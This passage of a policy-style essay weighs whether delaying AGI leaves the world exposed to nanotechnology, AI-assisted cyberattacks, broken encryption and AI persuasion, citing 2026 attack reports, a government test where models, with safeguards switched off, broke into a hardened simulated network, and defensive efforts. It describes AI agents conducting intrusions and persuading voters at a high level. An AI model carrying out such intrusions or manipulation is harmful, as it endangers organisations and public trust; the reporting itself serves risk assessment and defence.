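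The economist Robin Hanson is more generous in *My Critique Of Drexler*, where he judges that little in Drexler's 1992 technical book is likely to be very wrong. His view is compatible with the Council's, because a design can obey the laws of physics even if nobody is able to build it.

Progress since then has been narrow. Researchers can use the tip of a scanning microscope to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, so that phosphorus atoms settle in the gaps. By 2025 engineers were making experimental quantum processors this way. The method is precise but slow, it places one kind of atom in one kind of crystal, and it needs a machine vastly larger than its product. Protein design, the first stage of Drexler's plan, has advanced much further. The later stages, in which proteins would build tougher machines and those machines would build almost anything, remain proposals.

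### When it might arrive, and what AI has to do with it

Calculations like Freitas's can establish what is physically impossible, but not when the machines might be built. Drexler predicted in 1986 that assemblers and nanotechnology would sweep the world within ten to fifty years, or by 2036 at the latest. Peterson and colleagues wrote in 2017 that Level 4 was still decades away and that the other risks they considered were more urgent.

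They expect the biological dangers to come first, and regard them as related to the nanotechnological ones. Living cells already run on molecular machines, so biotechnology is in theory a subset of nanotechnology, limited to machines like those found in nature. Advanced nanotechnology could be used to attack people in every way that biotechnology can, and in other ways too. A world that was safe against it would therefore also be safe against engineered plagues. The reverse does not follow, because a vaccine would not stop a swarm of diamond machines, so work on biological defence is at best a start on defence against nanotechnology.

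The arrival date may depend heavily on AI. Drexler expected better computer-aided design to speed up the programme, but the best software of 1986 could not predict how a long protein would fold, which he listed as an obstacle. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that problem for single proteins in 2020, and other AI systems now design new proteins. If the remaining stages are as hard as the past forty years suggest, people may need AGI, or something close to it, to complete them soon.

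If AGI would bring molecular manufacturing sooner, delaying AGI also delays the nanotechnological threat. Suppose, using invented numbers, that molecular manufacturing would arrive five years after AGI's launch, or in 2070 without AGI. Launching AGI in 2030 would bring the technology in 2035, and launching it in 2040 would bring it in 2045. In neither case would humanity face nanotechnology without AGI. Only a delay beyond 2070 would create the exposure that Goertzel fears. Waiting until 2080, for example, would create ten years of it.

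This considerably weakens the nanotechnological part of the case for building AGI quickly, at least as an argument against a pause of a few years. It also weakens Bostrom's 2003 argument that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology, since there is little need to hurry if nanotechnology is unlikely to come first.

The reply is that AlphaFold is not an AGI, so a pause that stopped only AGI would still leave chemists with steadily better design tools. These might bring the date forward from 2070 to, for example, 2045, and a 20-year pause beginning in 2030 would then no longer be safe in this respect. Freitas and Merkle similarly argue that a ban on nanotechnology research itself would fail and, in the meantime, would mostly hold back responsible groups working on defences.

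Designs could also accumulate during a pause. Peterson and colleagues expect engineers to be able to simulate advanced nanotechnology well before anyone can build it, and propose using the interval to design defences openly, for release everywhere at once. Weapons designers could use the same interval. If they did, many weapon designs might be ready to use as soon as the first assembler worked, and the warning Goertzel expects from visible advances in hardware would be less useful than he supposes.

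## Information threats: cyberattacks, broken encryption and deception in the field

People are already using AI to attack information systems on a large scale, so the evidence here comes mostly from observed attacks. In the autumn of 2026, agencies in several countries reported a sharp rise in attacks that use AI agents. So far the harm consists of stolen data, interrupted services and lost money. Whether these attacks make it dangerous to delay AGI depends on whether they could kill large numbers of people and whether stopping them would require an AGI.

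### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that steer AI agents through the stages of a break-in. Developers wrote these programs to help organisations test their own defences, but criminals now run them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC named Artex as the most prominent framework.

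The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploit are new. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems among them. Organisations don't need an AGI to fix these weaknesses, and could have done so years ago. Many left them unfixed and avoided harm because there were too few skilled attackers to try every system. AI is ending that shortage, and people fear it will do the same in biology.

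Japan has some of the clearest figures on data breaches. Companies there must report breaches of personal data to a regulator within three to five days of discovering them. According to *Double Trouble*, an article on Nippon.com, the regulator received 2,094 reports between 1 April and 16 October, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year. Of these, 830 came in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, up from an average of about seven a day from April to September. The breaches exposed some 260 million personal records, more than twice the population of Japan.

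The regulator's figures probably overstate the rise in separate attacks, because one attack on a cloud provider can affect many companies, each of which may file its own report. The figures also don't show how many attackers used AI, although observers think many did. Most of the 830 October breaches were fairly small: 588 affected fewer than 100,000 people each, and four affected more than 10 million.

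On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers were using AI to carry out various stages of intrusions with little human involvement. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that these campaigns had begun by October and targeted critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement. Intruders had recently entered an unclassified CIA system and a national FBI database of warrants and background checks. Officials increasingly suspect hackers linked to China, which rejects the allegation.

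More attacks do not always mean more serious ones. The NCSC counted 80 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025) reported that the agency had handled 429 incidents the year before and classed nearly half as nationally significant. The agency may have changed how it counts, and the newer figure stops just before the autumn rise. Still, serious incidents do not seem to have multiplied in a year when AI models became much better at hacking.

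### More known flaws, the same share exploited

AI also helps people find flaws in software. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly catalogued flaws for 2026 by 13 November. Another count gives 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the firm is seeing to AI-assisted searching.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, but the total number of flaws has doubled. At that rate, attackers would exploit about 1,400 flaws this year, compared with about 670 last year. The share could also rise later, because attackers often take months to use a flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the median time between a flaw's publication and its known exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down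 from 120 days in 2025.

Other figures in the same article are more reassuring. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI, or 1.3%, which is about the usual rate. The number of flaws exploited within a month of publication held steady at roughly 200, even though far more flaws were published. Patrick Garrity, who did the analysis for VulnCheck, concludes that for now the strongest models are more likely to help defenders than attackers. This seems right for reported flaws, but a flaw that an attacker finds and keeps secret does not enter the count until someone notices the attack.

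### The UK institute's hardest network

Records of real attacks lag behind what the newest models can do, because most attackers do not have those models or cannot use them freely. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, therefore builds simulated company networks and lets models attack them. It spent five months on one called Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

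The network belonged to a fictional company with sensitive research. It had strong security controls, and the institute had not built in a way past them. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

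Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models devised new techniques and built their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier tests. There is little record of this in real attacks. The NCSC had said in its annual report that AI was more likely to scale up existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities.

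The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways:

- The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- The network had automated protection, but nobody, human or AI, was watching for intruders and responding to them.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended.
- One of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons.

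The network was also small and had no real users. The NCSC said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But real networks are often less secure than this one, and the agency thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

These models still cannot break some targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, found that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges on real software and hardware and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top "Elite" class.

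### A weakness in the new encryption

A successful attack on encryption could affect almost every system at once, since banks, governments and websites all rely on a few standard methods. Older methods such as RSA would fail against a large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers can. Nobody has built one that large, but governments are already moving to replacements. The two main US replacement standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on the mathematics of lattices.

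A lattice is a regular grid of points, in this case in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, the public key is an awkward description of the grid and the private key is a convenient one. The private key makes it easy to find the grid point nearest to a given position, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with only the public key, even on a quantum computer.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices reporting findings by an unreleased Claude model. One describes a new quantum attack. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains that the attack could beat earlier methods on much larger versions of certain lattice problems. At the sizes used in practice, it would take far more computing than the best known attacks, which are also impractical.

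That assessment comes from the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers. The panel estimated that breaking today's standards in this way would take at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). If every atom in the observable universe had been a computer doing a billion operations a second since the Big Bang, their total number of operations would have only about 107 digits.

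The panel also said it is reasonable to expect improvements to the attack. Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run, though its other three papers strengthened confidence in a slower alternative. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*, the panel advises organisations to continue the switch to post-quantum cryptography, because a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the older systems. It also recommends combining methods that rest on different mathematics and building systems that let engineers quickly replace one method with another.

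Here AI research exposed a possible weakness and gave people time to deal with it. Anthropic showed the findings privately to several cryptographers before publishing them, and Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that there is plenty of time to change course if necessary. The weakness was already in the mathematics, so a pause in AI research would have left it for someone else to discover, who might have kept it secret. This is a point in favour of speed, although the model that made the discovery was not an AGI.

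The next discovery may come with less warning. In a paper published a week earlier, researchers had used AI to make a theoretical quantum attack on RSA more efficient, which might bring forward the date when such an attack becomes possible. Hindustan Times reports that in early December the US National Security Agency also referred to unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies. According to Knodel, that agency and two other US cyber authorities say the administration has accelerated the switch to the new methods. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, and until 2035 for the rest. Even a prompt fix would not protect messages that someone has already copied to decrypt later.

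### Persuasion and impersonation

Attackers can deceive people without exploiting a software flaw. Since at least 2023, impostors have posed as senior American officials, and they now use AI-generated voice messages and texts. National Law Review's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025) describes requests for money, documents and login codes. These schemes are mostly fraud and spying against individuals, but the larger fear is that AI could change what whole populations believe.

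Experiments show that chatbots can change political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51%, while tailoring its arguments to the individual made much less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

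Opinions about candidates can be harder to change. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before national elections in three countries. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the shifts were around 10 points.

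Suppose one voter in twenty has such a conversation and a tenth of those voters switch sides as a result. Half a percent of the electorate then changes its vote, and if all of them switch in the same direction, the margin moves by one percentage point, which is enough to decide a close election. This estimate is probably too high, because participants in an experiment agree to talk to the chatbot, while voters can ignore it and hear from the other side as well. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments on ordinary campaigning and found an average effect of about zero on whom Americans voted for.

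Studies of AI in real elections are weaker evidence, because they can count fakes but can't easily measure their effect on the result. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found no intent to deceive in half of the cases they examined. They judged that people could have made much of the deceptive material cheaply without AI.

None of this comes close to a catastrophe in a single election. Deception might do more damage if it slowly made people unable to agree on facts, or if it helped a government make itself impossible to remove, which was one of Ord's examples of an existential catastrophe. These experiments lasted only a few weeks, so they can neither support nor rule out either possibility, and models have become much more capable since then.

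### Could these attacks cause mass death?

Infrastructure is the most obvious route for cyberattacks to harm people, because computers control the electricity and clean water they depend on. Hackers linked to Iran affected water systems across the United States in 2026, according to *FBI working with private sector and US allies* (Combs, 2026). Britain and the EU have blamed Russia's security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that 500,000 people could have lost power in winter if the attack had succeeded. AI can do some of this work too. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview defeated the UK AI Security Institute's simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts.

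The Texas blackout of February 2021 gives some idea of how many people a cyberattack on a power grid would be likely to kill. A winter storm cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses, in some cases for days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. If about 11 million people lost power, that is roughly 2 deaths per 100,000 people affected. At the same rate, the Polish attack would have killed about a dozen people, and a similar blackout across the whole United States would have killed about 7,500.

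A blackout that lasted for months would be far worse per person, because water, food deliveries and hospitals would fail as well. To cause one, attackers would probably have to destroy large equipment that takes a long time to replace, in many places at once, and keep repair crews from restoring power by other means. When hackers cut off about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015, operators restored power within hours by working the switches by hand. No cyberattack so far has come close to causing a national blackout that lasted months. Even then, other countries could help, so it is hard to see how such a blackout would lead to extinction.

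A nuclear war could kill far more people, and false alarms of nuclear attack have happened without any hacking. In 1979 a training exercise on the computers of the North American air defence command looked like a large Soviet missile attack. In 1983 Soviet satellites falsely detected five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false. Both times people had other evidence, such as radar or, in 1983, the oddly small number of missiles. A hacker who wanted to start a war would have to corrupt several independent sources of warning, or strike during a crisis in which leaders already expected an attack.

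Deceiving a leader might be easier than hacking a warning system. In November 2008, while gunmen were attacking Mumbai, a hoax caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war, and Pakistan put its forces on high alert. AI can now clone voices, so a future hoax caller could be more convincing. There is no public evidence that an AI-made fake has brought two nuclear powers close to war, but the relevant systems and procedures are secret, so outsiders might not know.

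The nuclear route is therefore plausible but poorly supported, and its effect on the risk of extinction may be small. Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 over a century. If AI-assisted hacking and deception doubled that risk, they would add about 0.001 percentage points a year. The addition is much larger if we count deaths rather than extinction, because the tournament's superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100.

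### What a delay would leave in place

Most of the attacks of autumn 2026 used AI that is already available. As in biology, a pause would leave attackers with the open models they already have, and with Artex. The UK institute thinks that better supporting software and larger budgets would improve on its results without any new model, so attacks could grow more effective during a pause. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues found that extra training could make a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

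People who favour speed see this as a reason to keep going, because attackers have their tools and a pause would deny defenders better ones. They can also argue that the best closed models are only slightly ahead of open ones. The NCSC cites an estimate that open models lag the leaders by four to six months, and expects models comparable to Astra to be openly available during 2027. If the leading companies paused for a year while open-model developers carried on, they would lose the lead that lets them give defenders early access.

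People who favour caution point out that the attackers got their tools from AI developers. Each stronger model that becomes public adds to the threat permanently, so the best time to stop is before the next release. A pause that began now and also covered open models could keep anything like Astra from becoming freely available, but by 2028 it would probably be too late. On this view, AGI might help defenders, but its developers would be asking the world to accept another irreversible release to repair the damage from earlier ones.

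The field evidence currently supports the cautious side somewhat better, because the attacks are costly but not catastrophic, and most of them exploit weaknesses that organisations already know how to fix. The UK institute's test is the main reason to doubt that this will last, since a fix such as changing a default password would be little help against a model that works out a new way in for $168.

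## How far advanced AI protects against these threats, and what works without it

Attackers can use AI too, so it protects against engineered plagues and cyberattacks only if it helps defenders more than attackers, and soon enough. For example, a model that can break into a company's network can also search it for weaknesses on the company's behalf. McAleese expected an aligned superintelligence to protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, by devising new technologies or by settling space so that civilisation could outlive the Earth. That may be right for asteroids, because they involve no attacker who could also use AI.

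### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. One way to measure it is by how much defenders must spend to cancel each extra dollar that attackers spend. Defence has the advantage if that amount is ten cents, and attack does if it is ten dollars. The idea comes from the study of war, where the political scientist Robert Jervis used it in 1978 to explain why states that want peace sometimes still arm against each other.

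A new tool can shift the balance between attackers and defenders even if both get it. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently has a probability *p* of finding any given one. If defenders fix every flaw they find, attackers are left with an average of 100*p*(1 − *p*) usable flaws. That is 9 when *p* is 0.1, 25 when it is 0.5, and about 1 when it is 0.99. Better tools therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern that Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described in 2019.

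This good outcome depends on defenders fixing the flaws they find. If they fix only half, attackers are left with 100*p*(1 − *p*/2) flaws, which is about 10, 38 and 50 for the same three values of *p*, so every improvement in the tools helps attackers.

AI speeds up some steps of defence more than others. A model can search thousands of programs for flaws at once, but fixing a flaw means changing the code without breaking anything else, and the people who know the code have limited time. The fix then has to reach every affected machine, including those whose owners have never heard of the problem, because an attacker needs only one unfixed machine.

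### Thousands of flaws found, hundreds fixed

Software provides the best evidence on how these steps work in practice. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic was withholding the model from the public because nobody had good enough safeguards against its misuse. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with an older model.

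Anthropic also uses its models to look for flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 2 November, it had found 37,966 possible flaws, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers, some of them unchecked, and the maintainers had patched 629, or about one in eight.

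Patrick Garrity's review of the programme for the security firm VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), is harsher. It counts just 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. In the two months before the count, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), another 4,866 flaws in the ledger had gone to maintainers but had no recorded fix.

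The figure of 217 is probably too low. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 for the same day, and Garrity has traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. But even by Anthropic's count, seven out of eight reported flaws were still unpatched.

Maintainers are short of time, and some have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Checking wrong reports leaves them less time for real ones. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor, and still had nine to assess. Companies that repair their own code are much faster. Anthropic reports that its business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

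The ledger also marks 1,654 entries as duplicates. Garrity says this is because other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Attackers can presumably find these flaws too, though so far they have exploited only 2 of the 442 flaws he traced.

### From the patch to the machine

Large companies can fix security flaws in large numbers. Microsoft released 1,411 fixes in October 2026, compared with just over 1,100 in all of 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs*, 2026). Microsoft credits language models for the volume, and attackers were already using only one of the flaws (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). In November the company fixed 1,093 more, bringing the year's total to over 5,100 (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

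Publishing a patch also shows attackers what changed, because they can compare the old code with the new. Microsoft's customers then have to install the patch, and big organisations often test it first in case it breaks something else. According to Microsoft figures in Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities*, the median time to patch is around two weeks for Windows workstations, more than a month for Windows servers and over ten weeks for Linux servers. Network appliances can stay unpatched for more than a year.

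Surveys of known exploited flaws, which organisations have most reason to fix quickly, find similar delays. Verizon puts the median at 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Moody's puts it at 87 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (2026). The surveys cover different organisations, which may explain the gap. Attackers are faster than either figure. The security firm Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited serious flaws in the third quarter of 2026 and found that they were exploited an average of three days after disclosure, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026).

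Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start, but openly available models are only about half a year behind the leading ones. Anthropic counted 629 patches almost seven months after the programme began, so the head start was largely gone before maintainers had fixed most of the flaws they knew about.

Knowing what their software is supposed to do should give defenders a lasting advantage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 old bugs in which programs broke their own unstated rules. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the bugs from the source code alone, and 20 when researchers also told it the rules. Without being told the rules, its successor, Mythos 5.2, found 15, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one. Some of that improvement may come from memory, because the newer models could recall many of the older bugs. On the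 nine bugs that no model recalled, the score rose from none to five.

### Proofs that code is safe

Patching one flaw in a piece of code can leave others for someone to find. A mathematical proof that the code has no flaws of a certain kind would mean there were none of that kind left to find. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, which specialises in such proofs, announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, the ready-made code that programmers build into their own software.

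RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes how Claude turned existing tests, which feed a program many inputs to see whether it crashes, into exact mathematical statements. Claude then proved that 239 entry points in the libraries would not crash under stated conditions, and a separate program checked the proofs. Where Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the repaired version. One bug, in an image decoder, showed up only with about 64 megabytes of input.

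Proving software correct used to take experts years. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years. Google DeepMind has since used AI agents to verify the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the agents wrote 5.3 million lines of proof about the compiled program's instructions and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to review.

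These guarantees are limited. The library proofs apply only to programs that run one task at a time on one type of processor, in a simulated environment. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that somebody must first specify how an application should behave, and that designers cannot anticipate everything its users will do. A proof also doesn't stop an attacker who has a stolen password, and many of the attacks of autumn 2026 began with a stolen password or something equally simple.

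All of these results came from AI short of AGI. An AGI could probably do better, because checking reports, writing patches and testing them are mostly intellectual work. This makes software the most favourable case for Goertzel's argument. But existing models already do some of that work and are improving quickly. The remaining obstacles are often permission or money. An AGI could not update a hospital's firewall unless the hospital let it, and some old equipment has to be replaced rather than patched.

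### A vaccine designed in three days

In biology the slow steps are physical. For example, Moderna finished designing its COVID-19 vaccine almost immediately after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 10 January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise the vaccine until 343 days after the genome was published.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
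| Design | 10–13 January | 3 | Choosing the genetic sequence |
| First doses | 13 January–16 March | 63 | Manufacture, safety checks, permission for a trial |
| Early trials | 16 March–27 July | 133 | Finding a safe and effective dose, preparing the large trial |
| Large trial and review | 27 July–18 December | 144 | Waiting for infections, checking the results |

An AGI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved three days, less than 1% of the total time. The large trial had about 30,000 volunteers, and researchers had to wait until enough of them caught the virus in everyday life. The main analysis used 196 cases, 185 of them among people who had received a placebo. Even without an AGI, better planning might have shortened the gaps between stages, and deliberately infecting volunteers might have shortened the trial.

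Distributing vaccines after authorisation also took time. By the end of 2021, more than half of the world's people had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had.

Diagnostic testing followed the same course. Researchers in Berlin had a laboratory test ready within days of seeing the genome, and the World Health Organization published their method on 13 January. The United States made its own test, but many laboratories found that the kits they received in February did not work properly. The problem took weeks to fix, and the virus spread largely undetected during that time.

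COVID-19 may have been an unusually easy case for vaccine design, however, because scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years and already knew which protein to copy and how to hold it in the right shape. An HIV vaccine has proved much harder to design. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have one ready for testing in about two years, but there is still no effective vaccine. An AGI might help a great deal against an engineered pathogen that posed a similar design problem, because manufacturing could not begin until that problem was solved.

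Preparation can shorten the physical steps. When Rwanda declared an outbreak of Marburg virus on 27 September 2024, the non-profit Sabin Vaccine Institute already had an experimental vaccine in storage. Health workers began receiving it nine days later. The outbreak ended in December after 66 known cases, though nobody can tell how much the vaccine contributed. An international plan called the 100 Days Mission aims to have vaccines ready for use within 100 days after a new threat appears, mainly by doing as much of the work as possible beforehand.

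### Nanotechnology: argument only

Molecular assemblers do not exist, so nobody has tested a defence against them. In 1986 Drexler proposed "active shields", fleets of defensive machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators much as white blood cells hunt bacteria. Freitas's net-carrying robots are a worked example. An AGI might well be able to design such a system, but this is a guess, because neither AGI nor the replicators exist.

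Some proposed protections would not need an AGI. In Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", replicating machines carry no instructions and follow a signal from a central computer, so they stop when the signal stops. This would prevent many accidents, but it would not stop someone from deliberately building machines without the safeguard, and weapons are a more likely danger than accidents.

### Biological defences available now

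Several biological defences need no AGI. Some work against almost all pathogens, including new ones, so people can install them before an outbreak.

Screening DNA orders is among the cheapest protections that work without advanced AI. Free screening software exists, but not every supplier uses it well. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 suppliers, with the FBI's knowledge, by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 sent them. Most of the remedy is to make all suppliers screen orders the way careful ones already do. Small machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory are a harder problem because there is no DNA order to inspect.

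Wastewater can reveal an outbreak before doctors notice it. In 2013 Israeli laboratories found wild poliovirus in sewage although nobody had been paralysed. The health ministry gave an additional vaccine to hundreds of thousands of children, and no case of paralysis followed. Most wastewater monitoring programmes look for a list of known viruses. To spot an unknown one, laboratories have to sequence all the genetic material in a sample, which costs far more because the virus makes up only a tiny share of that material.

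A reusable rubber respirator costs roughly $40 with filters. American workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted one cuts the wearer's exposure to airborne contaminants by 90 percent. Giving one to each of the roughly 55 million Americans who worked in essential jobs in 2020 would cost about $2.2 billion. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion, some 7,000 times as much. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, an epidemic shrinks once precautions prevent more than two-thirds of infections. Respirators could prevent many of the infections at work, but hardly anybody would wear one at home.

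Far-ultraviolet light may be easier to live with, because at a wavelength of about 222 nanometres it kills microbes but barely penetrates skin or the surface of the eye, so lamps can stay on while people are in the room. Eadie and colleagues (2022) installed five lamps in a room-sized chamber and reduced the amount of live airborne bacteria by 98.4%, as much as replacing the air 184 times an hour. It is less certain whether this prevents disease in ordinary buildings, where people also catch infections in rooms without lamps. A randomised trial of germicidal ultraviolet lamps in South Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no clear reduction on its main measure.

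Filters and ultraviolet light should work on mirror bacteria as well, because neither depends on the handedness of molecules. They would protect people indoors, but not crops or wild animals.

Narrow AI tools can strengthen these defences. Software for designing proteins exposed the weakness in DNA screening, and researchers then improved the screening. Protein designers at the University of Washington used computers to devise the structure of a COVID-19 vaccine. South Korea approved it in June 2022, a year and a half after the first vaccines, so here too the delay came from steps other than design.

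### Speeding up protection and slowing down danger

These defences are natural candidates for differential technological development, an idea Bostrom introduced in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He thought a ban on a dangerous technology would probably fail eventually, but that people could still influence the order in which technologies arrive. With nanotechnology, for example, it would be better to have the defensive systems before the weapons.

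Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues made the idea more precise in 2022 by sorting protective technologies according to how they work. Some make a risky technology safer, as screening does for DNA synthesis. Others defend against its effects, as vaccines do. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less danger, as wind and solar power do when they replace fossil fuels.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a more optimistic version called "d/acc" in November 2023. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. He wants rapid progress in technologies that make defence easier, such as clean indoor air, secure software and tools that help people judge what is true. He also wants them to work without anyone in overall control, which is almost the opposite of Goertzel's AI Nanny. In January 2025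 he added that if defence proved too slow, governments might need a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two.

Critics object that research is hard to sort this way. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that participants in a discussion the Federation held in September 2025 said that "everything exciting is dual-use". They gave the example of drug discovery, where the same advances can help people design poisons. Glasswing has this problem too, since a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

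Protective research can be hard to separate from dangerous research. In 2021 the US Agency for International Development began a $125 million project to collect unknown viruses from wild animals and identify those most likely to cause pandemics. Its supporters hoped to prepare vaccines early. Critics, including the biologist Kevin Esvelt, warned that a list of viruses able to start a pandemic would also be a list of potential weapons. The agency ended the project in 2023.

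The objection is strongest for knowledge and general-purpose software, and much weaker for equipment. A respirator or an ultraviolet lamp is almost useless to someone planning a plague, except perhaps for personal protection. A hacker learns little from a proof that a program cannot crash, except to look for another target. Governments can therefore start on such defences without first classifying all of science.

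Slowing a dangerous technology requires rivals to agree, but a single country can stock respirators or sequence its sewage whatever its rivals do. The other common objection, that coordination is hard, therefore applies mainly to slowing dangerous technologies. Speeding up protective ones requires only somebody willing to pay, which can be a problem because a building owner who cleans the air mostly protects other people. Governments exist partly to pay for this kind of protection, though they have often neglected pandemic defences between pandemics.

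### What only AGI could remove

The cost of waiting for AGI depends on how much of each threat would remain after people had done what they could without one.

AGI is currently almost unnecessary for defending against cyberattacks. Most attacks exploit weaknesses that organisations know how to fix, and existing models can find and repair many of the others. This would change if attackers got an AGI, but then some developer would already have built it. Replacements for vulnerable encryption also exist, but installing them is slow.

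It is less clear that AGI would protect against deception, because nobody has shown that it would do more to protect a society's shared knowledge than to help someone manipulate it. Without AGI, a leader can still check a suspicious call by ringing back on a known number, and ordinary people can check claims. Slaughter and colleagues found in 2025 that attaching a user-written correction to a post on the social network X cut further reposts by nearly half, although many corrections appeared after most of the spread had happened.

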